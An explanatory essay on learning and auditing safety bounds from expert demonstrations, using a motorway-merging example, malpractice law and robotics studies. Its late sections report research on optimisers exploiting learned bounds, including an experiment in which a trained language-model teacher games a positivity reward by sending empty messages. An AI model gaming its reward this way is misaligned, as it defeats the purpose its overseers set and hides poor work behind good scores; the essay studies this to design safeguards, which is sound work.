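Pooling people's records also helps in a simpler way, without modelling anyone's taste. A single walk across the rocks by the rock-lover shows that rocks are allowed, even if the grass-lover would always go round them. Likewise, a second driver's acceptable merge at 1.1 seconds shows that such a gap is allowed, even if the first driver avoids it. Tastes should matter more for places that nobody visited, because the learner then has to judge whether anyone would have wanted to go there. If all the experts avoid a place because they dislike it, it still looks forbidden.

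The method requires someone to choose the number of types in advance, and it can infer only absolute prohibitions. If the threshold for adding a prohibition is too low, the method also forbids places that the experts merely disliked.

### Ability and equipment

Experts also keep their distance from a limit when their equipment could not avoid crossing it from any closer. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish two sets of situations. The *failure set* contains situations where failure has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. The *backward reachable tube* contains the failure set and every situation from which failure is unavoidable, such as a car heading for the tree too fast to stop or turn away. They prove that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the tube rather than the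 failure set.

Suppose one driver's only rule is never to hit a tree, and another driver must also avoid every situation from which a hit is unavoidable. The extra rule excludes no additional routes, because any route that enters such a situation ends in a hit, which the first rule already forbids. Both drivers can therefore choose from the same routes and, if they have the same aims, will choose the same ones. No record of their driving can show which rule they follow.

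The learner ends up with the larger set because it forbids attractive places that the expert never visits. The proof assumes that the expert's behaviour varies enough to sometimes reach every safe situation, and that the learner solves its optimisation problem perfectly. Under these assumptions, the expert misses only the doomed situations. A real expert with habits also never reaches many safe situations, so the learned bounds would forbid those too.

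A braking example shows how much depends on the vehicle. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* with deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, ignoring reaction time. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² and a lorry that can brake at 4 m/s² both approach a stationary queue at 20 m/s.

- The car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop.
- The lorry needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres.

For both the car and the lorry, failure means hitting the queue. But a competent lorry driver is never within 50 metres of the queue at 20 m/s, so bounds learned from the lorry forbid being that close at that speed, while bounds learned from the car only forbid being within 25 metres.

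If an engineer puts the lorry's bounds into the car, the car must slow down twice as far from the queue as it needs to. Putting the car's bounds into the lorry can be dangerous. A system that checks only whether the present situation is allowed would let the lorry travel at 20 m/s when it is 40 metres from the queue, and even with full braking it would reach the queue at about 9 m/s. A program that plans the whole approach using the lorry's own brakes avoids this, because it correctly calculates that the lorry must start braking at least 50 metres away to stay within the car's bounds.

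Qadri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for planners in general. Bounds learned from a machine that can stop and turn almost instantly are close to the failure set, so they transfer well to a clumsier machine. Bounds learned from a clumsy machine make an agile one too cautious, and even those from a moderately agile machine can make a clumsier one more cautious than necessary, although this doesn't happen in the braking example.

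Qadri and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. The agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units in either direction, and the less agile version by up to 0.7. They used about 200 demonstrations from each version, with various starting points and goals, and calculated the true tubes with a separate numerical method. The learned constraints resembled these tubes and, as predicted, the less agile car had the larger one. The remaining errors came partly from places that the demonstrations did not cover. The researchers suggest that earlier research missed the effect because it often used very agile machines.

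The motorway driver's 1.4 seconds could have the same kind of explanation. Suppose the 1.0-second rule applies until the joining car has matched the speed of the traffic. The traffic moves at 30 m/s, and the car joins at 24 m/s and accelerates at 1.5 m/s². The car behind gains 6²/(2 × 1.5) = 12 metres before the speeds match, which shortens the gap by 0.4 seconds. To keep a gap of at least 1.0 second throughout, the driver must start with 1.4 seconds. In a car that accelerates at 3 m/s², the same driver could start with 1.2 seconds.

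For a program that drives the same car, the tube is more useful than the failure set because it includes when to start braking. It is a problem only if someone mistakes it for the rule or applies it to another machine. Qadri and colleagues propose, but do not test, learning a separate constraint from each of several machines and forbidding only what all of them forbid. With the car and the lorry, this would forbid driving at 20 m/s only within 25 metres of the queue, and adding a vehicle with better brakes would shrink the region further. They also suggest learning constraints from features that do not depend on how the machine moves, which requires that the new machine be able to match the expert's behaviour on those features.

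### Controls

A skilled demonstrator may be unable to use all of a capable machine's abilities. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, studied a robot arm that people operated with a joystick. The arm could move along all its axes at once, but the joystick moved it along only one at a time, so the operators had to move it in separate straight segments. The researchers distinguish such operators from poor demonstrators because the operators reach the right goal by the best means available to them.

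Behaviour cloning reproduced this slow style and took 100 seconds to pick up and place an object, while the method that Li and colleagues propose took 12 seconds. Their method learns only how close each situation is to the goal, not which actions the operator took, and it treats situations later in a demonstration as closer. The robot then explores and earns a reward for getting closer. When the robot passes through unfamiliar situations between two that have confident estimates, the method fills in the estimates between them, so that shortcuts also earn a reward.

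In a simulated maze, Li and colleagues limited the expert's acceleration to a tenth of what the robot could use. Four methods gave the following results.

| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Actions beyond the expert's range |
|---|---|---|
| New method (Li and colleagues) | 100% | 100% |
| GAIL | 69% | 71% |
| GAIfO (GAIL without the expert's actions) | 51% | 100% |
| Behaviour cloning | 12% | 69% |

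Such demonstrations would easily mislead a learner looking for bounds. In a small grid world from the same study, the expert could move only up, down, left and right, so it went along two sides of the grid to reach the opposite corner. It never took the diagonal, which was shorter. A learner that assumes the expert is optimising would treat this as strong evidence that the diagonal is forbidden, and every further demonstration would seem to confirm it.

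The new method does the opposite and treats everything outside the expert's range as available. This is fine if the expert moved slowly only because of the joystick. But Li and colleagues note that people also limit a demonstrator's controls for safety, and their method does not determine whether a limit was set for that reason. A robot that moves ten times as fast as the expert may do the job better, or may break a rule that the expert's controls enforced. In both cases the learner needs information about which actions the controls allowed. It can then avoid treating an action the expert could not take as one the expert refused, and someone can decide separately whether the limit should apply to the robot.

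### What malpractice law does with an expert's own practice

American courts regularly have to separate one expert's practice from a shared standard. To win a malpractice case, a patient usually needs an expert witness to establish the *standard of care*, the conduct that the profession requires. The LSU Law Center contrasts this with driving, where the legislature writes the rules and ordinary jurors can tell when someone breaks them. Medical standards come from the profession's customs, so a court cannot just look them up.

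Many courts hold that a witness does not establish the standard just by saying what they would have done. The Illinois Supreme Court took this position in *Walski v. Tiesenga* (1978), a thyroid surgery case. According to the law firm HeplerBroom, the patient's expert had described only his own practice and never testified about what was generally accepted. In another Illinois opinion, available from the Caselaw Access Project, a surgeon testified that he used a larger sizing tube than the defendant and added extra stitches. The court considered "mere testimony that another physician would have acted differently" insufficient. In *Stevenson v. Nauton*, a third Illinois case, the court said that what the expert would have done was irrelevant because the question was whether the defendant had departed from accepted or customary standards.

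This is because competent professionals can differ. One doctor may do more than the standard requires, or choose a different method that is equally acceptable, so a difference between two doctors does not show that either fell short. As the LSU Law Center explains in *The Expert's Role*, the standard need not prescribe a single course of action. A witness for the patient must say that the standard rules out what the defendant did, and a witness for the defence must say that the defendant's choice was an acceptable alternative. In terms of learning from demonstrations, the court wants to know the admissible set, and one doctor's habits are only a sample from it. The principle also applies outside medicine. ConstructionRisk's *Owners standard of care expert failed to identify the standard of care* (2025) describes a case against an architect that failed because the owner's expert never identified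 the profession's standard.

Courts disagree about whether an expert's own practice is relevant. In *Condra v. Atlanta Orthopaedic Group* (2009), a patient developed a serious bone marrow disease after taking the drug Tegretol, and argued that her doctor should have monitored her blood. A defence expert, Richard Franco, testified that monitoring was reasonable but not mandatory, though he had said before the trial that he usually monitored his own patients. The trial court kept that earlier statement from the jury, and the Supreme Court of Georgia held that this was a mistake.

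The Georgia court overruled its own earlier decision and allowed juries to use an expert's personal practice both as evidence of the standard and to test the expert's credibility. If experts routinely do something that they call optional, a jury may reasonably suspect that it is not optional. But the court also wanted judges to explain that a difference in views between physicians does not by itself prove malpractice. According to a concurring opinion in a later Georgia case, *Ga. Bone & Joint Surgeons, P.C. v. Keel* (2026), judges do not have to give this explanation.

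Franco resembles the motorway driver who leaves 1.4 seconds when the rule requires 1.0. A learner that saw only Franco's prescriptions would probably conclude that prescribing Tegretol without monitoring is unacceptable. The lawyers asked him and learned that he regarded monitoring as his own practice rather than a requirement, which his prescriptions alone could not have shown. But his answer could have been wrong or self-serving, so it did not settle whether monitoring was required. Georgia's approach seems right for demonstrations too. An expert's habits are evidence about the rule, and stronger evidence if other experts share them.

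The comparison with the standard of care doesn't hold when someone wants a program to follow one particular expert's standards. The standard of care belongs to the profession by definition, so one doctor's practice can't be enough to establish it. But if the motorway driver wants a car that merges as the driver does, it is right to forbid gaps below 1.4 seconds.

### One expert or several

Relying on one expert has advantages even when the aim is to learn a shared rule, because one expert's choices are compatible with each other. A mixture of two experts' choices may be unacceptable to both. Suppose one driver joins with a gap of 1.2 seconds and accelerates at 3 m/s², while another joins with a gap of 1.4 seconds and accelerates at 1.5 m/s². In the earlier calculation, both keep exactly 1.0 second to the car behind. A learner that pools gaps and accelerations separately might permit a gap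 of 1.2 seconds with an acceleration of 1.5 m/s², which would leave only 0.8 seconds.

A single expert also takes less effort to recruit and check. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that real datasets often combine demonstrators whose skill varies and is unknown, so its method has to allow for a different share of good and poor behaviour in each person's data. The method also assumes that people differ only in this share, and therefore cannot represent two equally good drivers with different habits. With one expert, the effort saved can go into repeated cases and a careful review.

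Learning from one expert also makes it clearer who is responsible for the bounds. If a hospital uses bounds learned from one named surgeon, its staff can ask that surgeon to explain or correct them. Bounds pooled from ten surgeons may permit something that only one of them did, and the other nine may be unwilling to defend it.

The main reason to use several experts is that their habits differ while the rule stays the same. Even the original driver's hundredth merge reflects the same *h*, whereas a second driver has a different one. If experienced drivers' personal limits are evenly spread between 1.0 and 1.8 seconds, there is a 50% chance that the second driver is willing to go below 1.4 seconds. The gain is smaller if the two trained together, because they may have picked up the same habits.

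Adding experts also adds their errors. Suppose each driver independently has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that some gap below 1.0 second is acceptable, and the other drivers' limits are spread as before. The learner could permit whatever at least one driver accepts, or only what at least two accept. The table assumes that each record is long enough to show the driver's personal limit.

| Drivers | Average learned limit if one driver is enough | Chance of a false permission | Average learned limit if two must agree | Chance of a false permission |
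|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 s | 10% | – | – |
| 2 | 1.27 s | 19% | 1.53 s | 1% |
| 5 | 1.13 s | 41% | 1.27 s | 8% |
| 10 | 1.07 s | 65% | 1.15 s | 26% |

The average limits are for groups in which nobody has the wrong belief. With two drivers, requiring agreement makes the bounds stricter than relying on one driver, but nearly removes the risk from a single driver's mistake. With five, the average limit falls from the single driver's 1.40 seconds to 1.27, closer to the real rule, and the chance of a false permission falls from 10% to 8%. With ten, the bounds are even closer to the real rule, but the chance that at least two drivers share the mistake rises to 26%.

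If a learner can get only a little of a second expert's time, it should use that time on situations missing from the main expert's record. In the motorway example, it should observe a second driver, who trained elsewhere and has a car with better acceleration, in dense traffic with gaps between 1.0 and 1.4 seconds. If this driver merges into a 1.1-second gap, the learner should record the acceleration along with the gap, because the merge may be acceptable only for a car that can speed up as quickly.

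## Auditing the learned bounds before deployment

The bounds have to be tested separately from the driver, because a reliable expert's record can still produce a bad estimate of the limit. The audit below has six steps, roughly in order of how much work they take. If the auditor changes the bounds after any step, they have to repeat the earlier steps with new cases.

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses |
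|---|---|---|
| 1. Held-out traces from the same expert | False prohibitions of things the expert does | False permissions, and errors the expert repeats |
| 2. Independent judgement of permitted actions | Common false permissions | Rare ones, and errors the judge shares |
| 3. Questions near the edge | Both kinds of error close to the limit | Mistaken beliefs, and features nobody asked about |
| 4. Stated confidence | Too few traces | Faults in the traces |
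| 5. Readable rules | Missing conditions and absurd rules | Plausible rules that are wrong |
| 6. Pressure from an optimiser | Rare false permissions that pay | Whatever the simulator leaves out |

### Step one: held-out traces from the same expert

The easiest test is to keep some of the driver's merges out of the fitting and count how many the learned bounds forbid. Each forbidden merge is a false prohibition, unless the merge was a mistake. Merges from later weeks are better for this than a random selection from the original 19, because merges from the same trip share traffic and weather.

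Leaving out each merge in turn, fitting the bounds to the other 18, and testing the one left out is useless if the bounds are just the range of the recorded gaps. The test fails when the shortest or longest gap is left out and passes otherwise, so the result is 2 failures in 19 whatever the gaps were. Testing the bounds on 30 new merges would be more informative. If the bounds permit all 30, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the calculation in step two, that the bounds forbid less than 10% of this driver's choices.

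Good results on this test are not evidence that the bounds are safe. The test contains only things the driver did, so bounds that permitted every gap down to zero would pass perfectly. Any systematic error in the driver's behaviour will also appear in the new merges, so bounds that permit the error will score better than bounds that forbid it.

### Step two: independent judgement of what the bounds allow

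To find false permissions, someone other than the driver has to judge actions that the bounds allow, including ones the driver never took. The auditor draws situations at random, picks a permitted action at random in each, and asks a second expert whether it would be acceptable.

Suppose that 1% of these actions are unacceptable. The chance that *n* independent cases include none of them is 0.99*ⁿ*. This is 5.004% for 298 cases and 4.95% for 299. So if the true failure rate were 1% or more, 299 cases would all pass less than 5% of the time, and a clean result puts the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. For a different rate ε, the number of cases is

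*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε), or roughly 3/ε when ε is small.

If the auditor is willing to accept one failure, the chance to keep below 5% is that of seeing none or one:

0.99*ⁿ* + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99*ⁿ*⁻¹.

Allowing one failure takes 473 cases, and allowing two takes 628. The auditor has to choose how many failures to allow before testing begins. An auditor who plans for 299 cases with no failures, finds one, and then continues to 473 gives bad bounds two chances to pass. Bounds with a failure rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

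A limit of 1% is also weak for driving. A car that joins a motorway twice a day could make seven unacceptable merges a year and still meet it. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, more than any panel will judge by hand. Step two is therefore much better at exposing bad bounds than at showing that bounds are good enough for road use.

The calculation assumes that the judge never passes an unacceptable merge. If the judge misses one in five, the auditor needs 373 clean cases instead of 299. Including some actions that the bounds forbid, without telling the judge which they are, makes it harder for the judge to approve cases out of habit. It also provides some evidence of whether the bounds forbid acceptable actions.

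The result applies only to conditions like those in the sample. Suppose the bounds fail in 5% of cases in heavy rain and never otherwise. If 2% of the test cases have heavy rain, the overall failure rate is 0.1%, and there is a 74% chance that a sample of 299 cases contains no failures. Where it rains heavily half the time, the same bounds would fail in 2.5% of cases. The sample should therefore come from the roads, traffic and weather in which the car will operate. It should also use the same model of car, since Qadri and colleagues showed that learned bounds depend on what the machine can do. If the bounds have to meet the 1% limit separately in each of four conditions, the auditor needs 299 cases for each, or 1,196 in total.

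### Step three: questions near the edge

Most randomly chosen cases are easy to judge. If permitted gaps run from 1.4 to 3.2 seconds, a judge will spend nearly all the time on gaps that nobody disputes, when the open question is whether 1.2 seconds is acceptable. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (December 2025) gives a systematic way to choose more informative cases. In this method, the learner chooses a start and a goal, and the expert travels between them by the shortest acceptable path.

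The learner models the unknown boundary with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an estimate at every point and a measure of how uncertain it is. Its data are the places where a demonstrated path seems to press against the boundary, meaning that the path would have been shorter if the constraint had let it. The algorithm then repeats four operations:

1. It draws several possible boundaries that fit the data.
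2. On each one, it finds the point where the model is least certain.
3. It chooses a start and a goal for which the shortest acceptable path should touch the boundary at that point.
4. It asks for a demonstration between them and adds the new contact points to the data.

For the third operation, the algorithm draws a line through the suspected obstacle, just behind the uncertain point, and places the start and goal on that line, on either side of the obstacle. The obstacle blocks the straight route, so the shortest detour should run along the boundary near the uncertain point. This works if the obstacle bulges outwards there, but the boundary may curve inwards instead, so the algorithm also tries a second pair of points on a line that crosses the boundary at right angles.

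The paper compares this with choosing starts and goals at random. In a simulation of a quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the learner correctly classified 99.19% of 27,000 test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.23% for random choice. For three obstacles in a simpler vehicle simulation, accuracy was between 99.56% and 100%, compared with 94.92% to 99.12% for random choice. Both methods classified most of the inside of each obstacle correctly, and the main gain was near the edges. The method also did better than random choice on a real robot arm, though the paper gives no overall accuracy for the arm because the space of its positions has seven dimensions.

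These experiments used demonstrators that minimised path length, so they do not show how well the method works when a human driver leaves a comfortable margin. The algorithm's settings also required a start or goal to have only a 55% estimated chance of being safe, and in one case 30%. Those thresholds do no harm in a simulation, but they are too low to justify sending a driver into real traffic.

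On the motorway, the auditor can show the driver simulated merges and ask whether each is acceptable. This also separates what the driver prefers from what the rule allows. If the limit is somewhere between 0.9 and 1.4 seconds, five questions that each halve the range narrow it to less than 0.02 seconds. But experts contradict themselves on close calls like these. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in five is 41%. Asking each question three times, with the repeats hidden among other cases, and taking the majority answer reduces this to 13%. If the limit varies with speed and rain, the best questions are about the combinations where the remaining candidate limits differ most.

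The second expert from step two should answer the same questions, because the driver's answers show only what the driver believes.

### Step four: stated confidence

Bounds learned from 20 traces can look the same as bounds learned from 2,000. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that takes a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to return bounds that are at least as strict as the true ones with that level of confidence.

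The fraction of people who would call a given piece of driving safe is unknown, so the learner uses a probability distribution over that fraction, called a *Beta distribution*. Its shape depends on two counts, one of evidence that the driving is acceptable and one of evidence that it isn't. A neural network produces these counts by comparing the driving with each of the expert's traces. Earlier methods used the average of such a distribution, but this one uses a lower value, which the true fraction exceeds with the chosen confidence.

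For example, if *n* traces count in favour and none against, the figure at 90% confidence is 0.1 raised to the power 1/(*n* + 1).

| Similar expert traces | Average estimate of the fraction who would say yes | Figure at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 32% |
| 9 | 91% | 79% |
| 99 | 99% | 98% |

The bounds therefore start out strict and loosen as similar traces accumulate, so the auditor can test whether the record is long enough. The auditor sets a confidence level and a required level of performance, such as finding a gap the car may use in 95% of attempts. If the car can't do that within the bounds, the learner needs more traces, or the auditor has to accept less confidence.

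Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and on two driving tasks based on recordings of real motorway traffic. In the driving tasks, the car had to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles or below 40 m/s. At 70% confidence, the share of runs that broke the true constraint fell below 30% for every robot except a pendulum, on which the rival methods also failed. For a walking robot at 80% confidence, violations fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 traces, and the reward rose with the number of traces. Raising the confidence setting from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

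These violation rates do not directly test the stated confidence. A confidence of 90% concerns whether the bounds as a whole are strict enough, while the violation rate is the share of runs that break the rule. If the bounds turn out to be too loose, which has a 10% chance of happening, the car may break the rule on every trip. The paper also gets its motorway example backwards. It describes the minimum distance between cars as one that the true minimum exceeds 90% of the time, but for the bounds to be at least as strict as the rule, the true minimum must not exceed that distance.

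Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats the experts as infallible and cannot guarantee no violations. Mistakes in the demonstrations can therefore lead it to assign high confidence to the wrong bounds.

Later work by Papadopoulos and Vouros deals with the same uncertainty differently. Their method keeps the values of actions in situations outside the demonstrations lower, on average, than the values of demonstrated actions. This encourages caution but doesn't give the auditor a confidence level to check.

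*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) relies on ranking, as did the earlier calculation of how often the driver's next gap falls outside the recorded range. Suppose people have marked 19 simulated merges as unsafe and a program gives each a danger score. An alarm that goes off at or above the lowest of those scores will miss the next unsafe merge at most one time in 20, provided that merge comes from the same source as the others. This guarantee requires examples of unsafe merges. The driver's record has none, but the judgements in steps two and three can supply some.

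### Step five: readable rules

When the bounds are a short list of written rules, a reviewer can notice that a rule about gaps has no condition for rain, which nobody can do by looking at the weights of a neural network. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns records of expert work into such rules, and reports 22 days of its use at a large Chinese logistics company.

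The experts were two auditors who approved or rejected appeals about liability for damaged parcels. Software recorded their screens, clicks and typing over 555 cases. An AI model turned 476 of these into structured accounts of what the auditor looked at and decided, and a language model condensed the accounts into 62 rules. The team then improved the rules over eight rounds. In each round they ran the rules on new cases, sorted the errors by cause (a missing rule, a wrong rule or two rules in conflict), and made a targeted correction for each cause. The automated version of this process undoes a correction if accuracy drops by more than two percentage points.

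Being able to read the rules helped the team find at least one serious error. In the fifth round, agreement with the auditors fell from 90% to 70%. The team traced the fall to a rule that rejected any case with a certain liability code. The company's software displays the current code, which an auditor may have changed a moment earlier, so the rule was treating the result of a decision as a reason for it. Changing the rule to use the auditor's recorded actions brought agreement back to 90%.

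For daily use, the company ran the rules as an ordinary computer program. The table compares that program with simply approving every appeal.

| Cases | Agreement if every case is approved | Agreement with the rules | Share of the auditors' rejections that the rules also rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used to develop the rules | 74.6% | 79.6% | 39% |
| 1,462 kept separate | 76.6% | 77.3% | 29% |
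| 894 from a recent week | 74.6% | 76.8% | 34% |

Agreement of 77.3% is only 0.7 percentage points higher than the 76.6% that approving everything would give. On the separate cases, the rules approved about 240 of the roughly 340 appeals that the auditors had rejected. For learned bounds, these errors are called apparent false permissions. They are the more serious kind of error here because, according to a comment in the program, a wrong rejection can go back for review but an approval is irreversible. An auditor should therefore ask for the two kinds of error separately and ignore any single figure for agreement.

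Even perfect agreement would show only that the rules reproduce the experts' decisions, including their mistakes. The auditors in this case saw the program's recommendation before they decided, and Zha and colleagues warn that this may have drawn their decisions towards it and inflated the results. They recommend a study in which the auditors decide without seeing the recommendation. Agreement can also rise because the rules have been fitted to the test cases. On the cases that guided the eight rounds, average agreement for five language models following the written rules rose from 69.2% to 78.9%, but on 40 other cases it fell from 76.4% to 75.1%.

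Reading the rules does not catch every problem. When an experienced practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a tidy decision tree of four, agreement dropped to about 67%, lower than approving every case would have achieved. The program may also run different rules from the ones the auditor read, so the auditor needs to test the version that will be deployed. On a further set of 139 cases, the program wrongly approved 23, and versions that followed written rules got 22 of those right. Many of these cases were appeals that offered no new evidence against an earlier finding. The written rules covered such appeals, but nobody had put that rule into the program.

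Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, separates six things that people may mean when they call a system auditable:

- The record of what happened is intact.
- A compressed copy reproduces the record exactly.
- The extracted rules cover new situations.
- Behaviour agrees in new situations.
- A policy assembled from the rules performs well.
- Estimates of future reward are reliable.

Liu tested programs trained to do two simple control tasks and found that passing one test did not imply passing another. Eight programs independently learned to balance a pole on a cart, and Liu extracted condition-and-action rules from each. The rule sets overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 means identical. Yet when two of the programs chose between two actions in 10,000 new situations, they agreed only 51.4% of the time. Always guessing the more common action would have been right 51.3% of the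 time. So even when two sets of learned bounds have similar rules, an audit still needs to compare what they permit in new cases.

The same paper shows that updating the bounds after deployment can be circular, because the new bounds are learned from behaviour that the old ones constrained. In one experiment, Liu made the programs obey their extracted rules during training, then extracted rules again from the resulting behaviour. About 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from situations where the rules had forced the action, and no rule was ever withdrawn. The motorway car would have the same problem. If the bounds forbid it from leaving a gap of less than 1.4 seconds, its own merges will always seem to confirm that limit.

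### Step six: pressure from an optimiser

A program that optimises within the bounds tends to find the false permissions that serve its objective, even ones so rare that random tests would probably miss them. Suppose one in 1,000 of the merges that the bounds permit is unacceptable, and that these are also the fastest. A random sample of 299 permitted merges has a 74% chance of containing none of them. But a program that compares 1,000 permitted options before each merge and takes the fastest will choose an unacceptable one 63% of the time.

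The auditor should therefore run the car's driving program in a simulator, keeping it within the learned bounds. The auditor then sends the judges the merges the program chose, in the same numbers as in step two. The auditor should also give the program more computing time than it will have on the road, because a later version may search harder. This test can find only the weaknesses that exist in the simulator.

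#### Why staying close to an imitation may not help

A common safeguard is to keep the program's behaviour close to that of a model that imitates people. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes how developers do this with language models trained on human feedback. The training maximises a reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence, which here is the average, over what the program does, of

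ln(probability under the program / probability under the imitation).

If the imitation gives an action a probability of 1 in 22,026 and the program always takes it, the divergence is ln(22,026), or about 10 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Taking actions that are very unlikely under the imitation therefore produces a large divergence, and taking an action with zero probability makes it infinite.

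Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this protection can fail when the reference is a learned imitation instead of the trusted person. Suppose the driver never merges below 1.0 second, but the demonstrations leave this uncertain, so the imitation gives such merges a 1% chance. By the usual measure, the imitation is very close to the driver, at 0.01 nats. A program that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the driver, because the program sometimes merges below 1.0 second and the driver never does.

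A capable optimiser can make this much worse in new situations. The argument assumes an ideal learner that weighs every computable account of the driver and prefers shorter ones. For any account that fits the record so far, there is another that agrees with it up to now but adds that, after some simple event that has never happened, the driver will do whatever maximises the program's reward. The record contains no evidence against this addition, because the event hasn't occurred. The learner gives the second account less weight only because it is longer, halving the weight for each extra bit. If the addition takes 20 bits, the second account has about a millionth of the first one's weight. The program can then wait for the event and maximise reward from then on, with a total penalty of about 14 nats.

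This penalty does not depend on how careful the driver was. More demonstrations help only by reducing the number of simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

No computer can run their ideal learner, so they also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model that was near the state of the art at the time. They trained a program to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral served as the imitation, and the program could diverge from it by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the program learned to send empty messages. The student's replies were then empty too, and the scoring model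 gave each one a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty messages, because after those Mixtral was also likely to produce empty messages. With 10 nats, the program did the same less reliably. An automated judge rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 10-nat program's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat program's in 89%.

Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher would keep silent like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the program was more than 10 nats from real people while staying within 10 nats of the imitation. They acknowledge that the experiment does not confirm the whole theory. The theorem is about behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The result still bears on learned bounds, because it shows an optimiser exploiting something that the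 imitation had failed to rule out.

#### Asking for help when uncertain

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitation. It keeps every account of the driver that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those accounts assigns to it. Suppose three accounts remain, and they assign probabilities of 30%, 25% and 20% to a gap of 2.0 seconds, and 5%, 1% and 0% to a gap of 0.9 seconds. The pessimistic imitation uses 20% and 0%. Its probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help.

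If the true account is among those kept, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the driver's own. Any program that stays within a given divergence of the pessimistic imitation is then at least as close to the driver, and can never do something to which the driver gives zero probability. The designer can make it as likely as desired that the true account is kept by setting the standard for plausibility low enough, but a lower standard leads to more requests for help. By an earlier theorem, the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests eventually become rare, though perhaps slowly. A probability that falls as one over the square root of the number of decisions would satisfy the theorem and still be 1% after 10,000 decisions.

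Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitation efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues have no experiments on it. A rough substitute would be to keep a handful of different models and take the lowest probability. They are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. The guarantee also protects only against things the driver never does, so if the driver sometimes merges at 0.8 seconds, the program may too.

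One objection to keeping a program close to human behaviour is that this rules out good new methods along with bad ones, and people often want a program to do what no expert could. Cohen and colleagues accept that their proposal could limit the performance of very capable systems. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) puts the pessimism in the reward instead. With an ordinary learned reward, its language models did much better with the KL penalty than without it, but with a pessimistic reward they did better without the penalty, even though they moved far from the reference model. This suggests that distance from an imitation is not harmful in itself when the program's estimate of success is suitably cautious, though it does not resolve the theoretical worry about situations that nobody has rated.

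The post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* is even more doubtful about the penalty. Its author suspects that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. The teacher experiment gives this some support, since a program could be penalized once for entering an unusual pattern and then continue with almost no further penalty.

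The problem comes from optimising against an imitation, not from imitation alone. A car that only copied the driver's merges would have no reason to look for the edge of what the bounds permit. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

Other researchers have studied asking for help without an imitation. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), a program never finds out how risky its actions were, and can learn only by asking a mentor what to do. The mentor need not be perfect, but the mentor's choice in one situation must be nearly as good in similar ones. The aim is to maximise the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of the chances at each step. This is demanding, since a 99.9% chance at each of 1,000 steps gives only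 37% overall. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on that model and adds a guarantee of high reward, so the program can't meet the theory's requirements through caution alone.

Timing is an obstacle to all of these proposals for a merging car, because a driver can't answer a question in the two seconds before a gap closes. The car would have to recognise an unfamiliar situation before it reached the slip road and hand over control there.

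### An audit record for the motorway

Suppose an auditor applies the six steps to the bounds from the 19 merges. The findings in this record are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bounds at the start | Gap to the car behind of at least 1.4 seconds |
| Intended use | Same model of car, accelerating at 1.5 m/s² or more. Three named junctions, dry roads, traffic at 30 to 33 m/s |
| Expert | Passed the repeated cases. Found no slips on reviewing the 19 merges |
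| Step 1 | 30 new merges by the same driver, all permitted |
| Step 2 | 299 random permitted merges, none unacceptable to a second driver who trained elsewhere |
| Step 3 | Both drivers accept 1.1 seconds and reject 0.9. They disagree about 1.0. **Limit lowered to 1.1 seconds.** Steps 1 and 2 repeated with new cases, no failures |
| Step 4 | At 90% confidence, the car finds a permitted gap in 96% of simulated attempts (target 95%). Too few traces in rain for any estimate |
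| Step 5 | The running program matches the written rule. A reviewer notes that the rule ignores the speed of the joining car |
| Step 6 | 299 merges chosen by the car's program, 12 unacceptable. In all 12, the car joined more than 3 m/s slower than the traffic |
| Revised bounds | 1.1 seconds if the car joins within 2 m/s of the traffic's speed, 1.4 seconds if it is 2 to 6 m/s slower. Otherwise the human driver takes over before the slip road |
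| Repeat of all steps | New cases throughout. No failures in 299 random merges or in 299 chosen by the program |
| Decision | Restricted use, with a human driver ready to take over. Ends with any change to the car, its software or the junctions |

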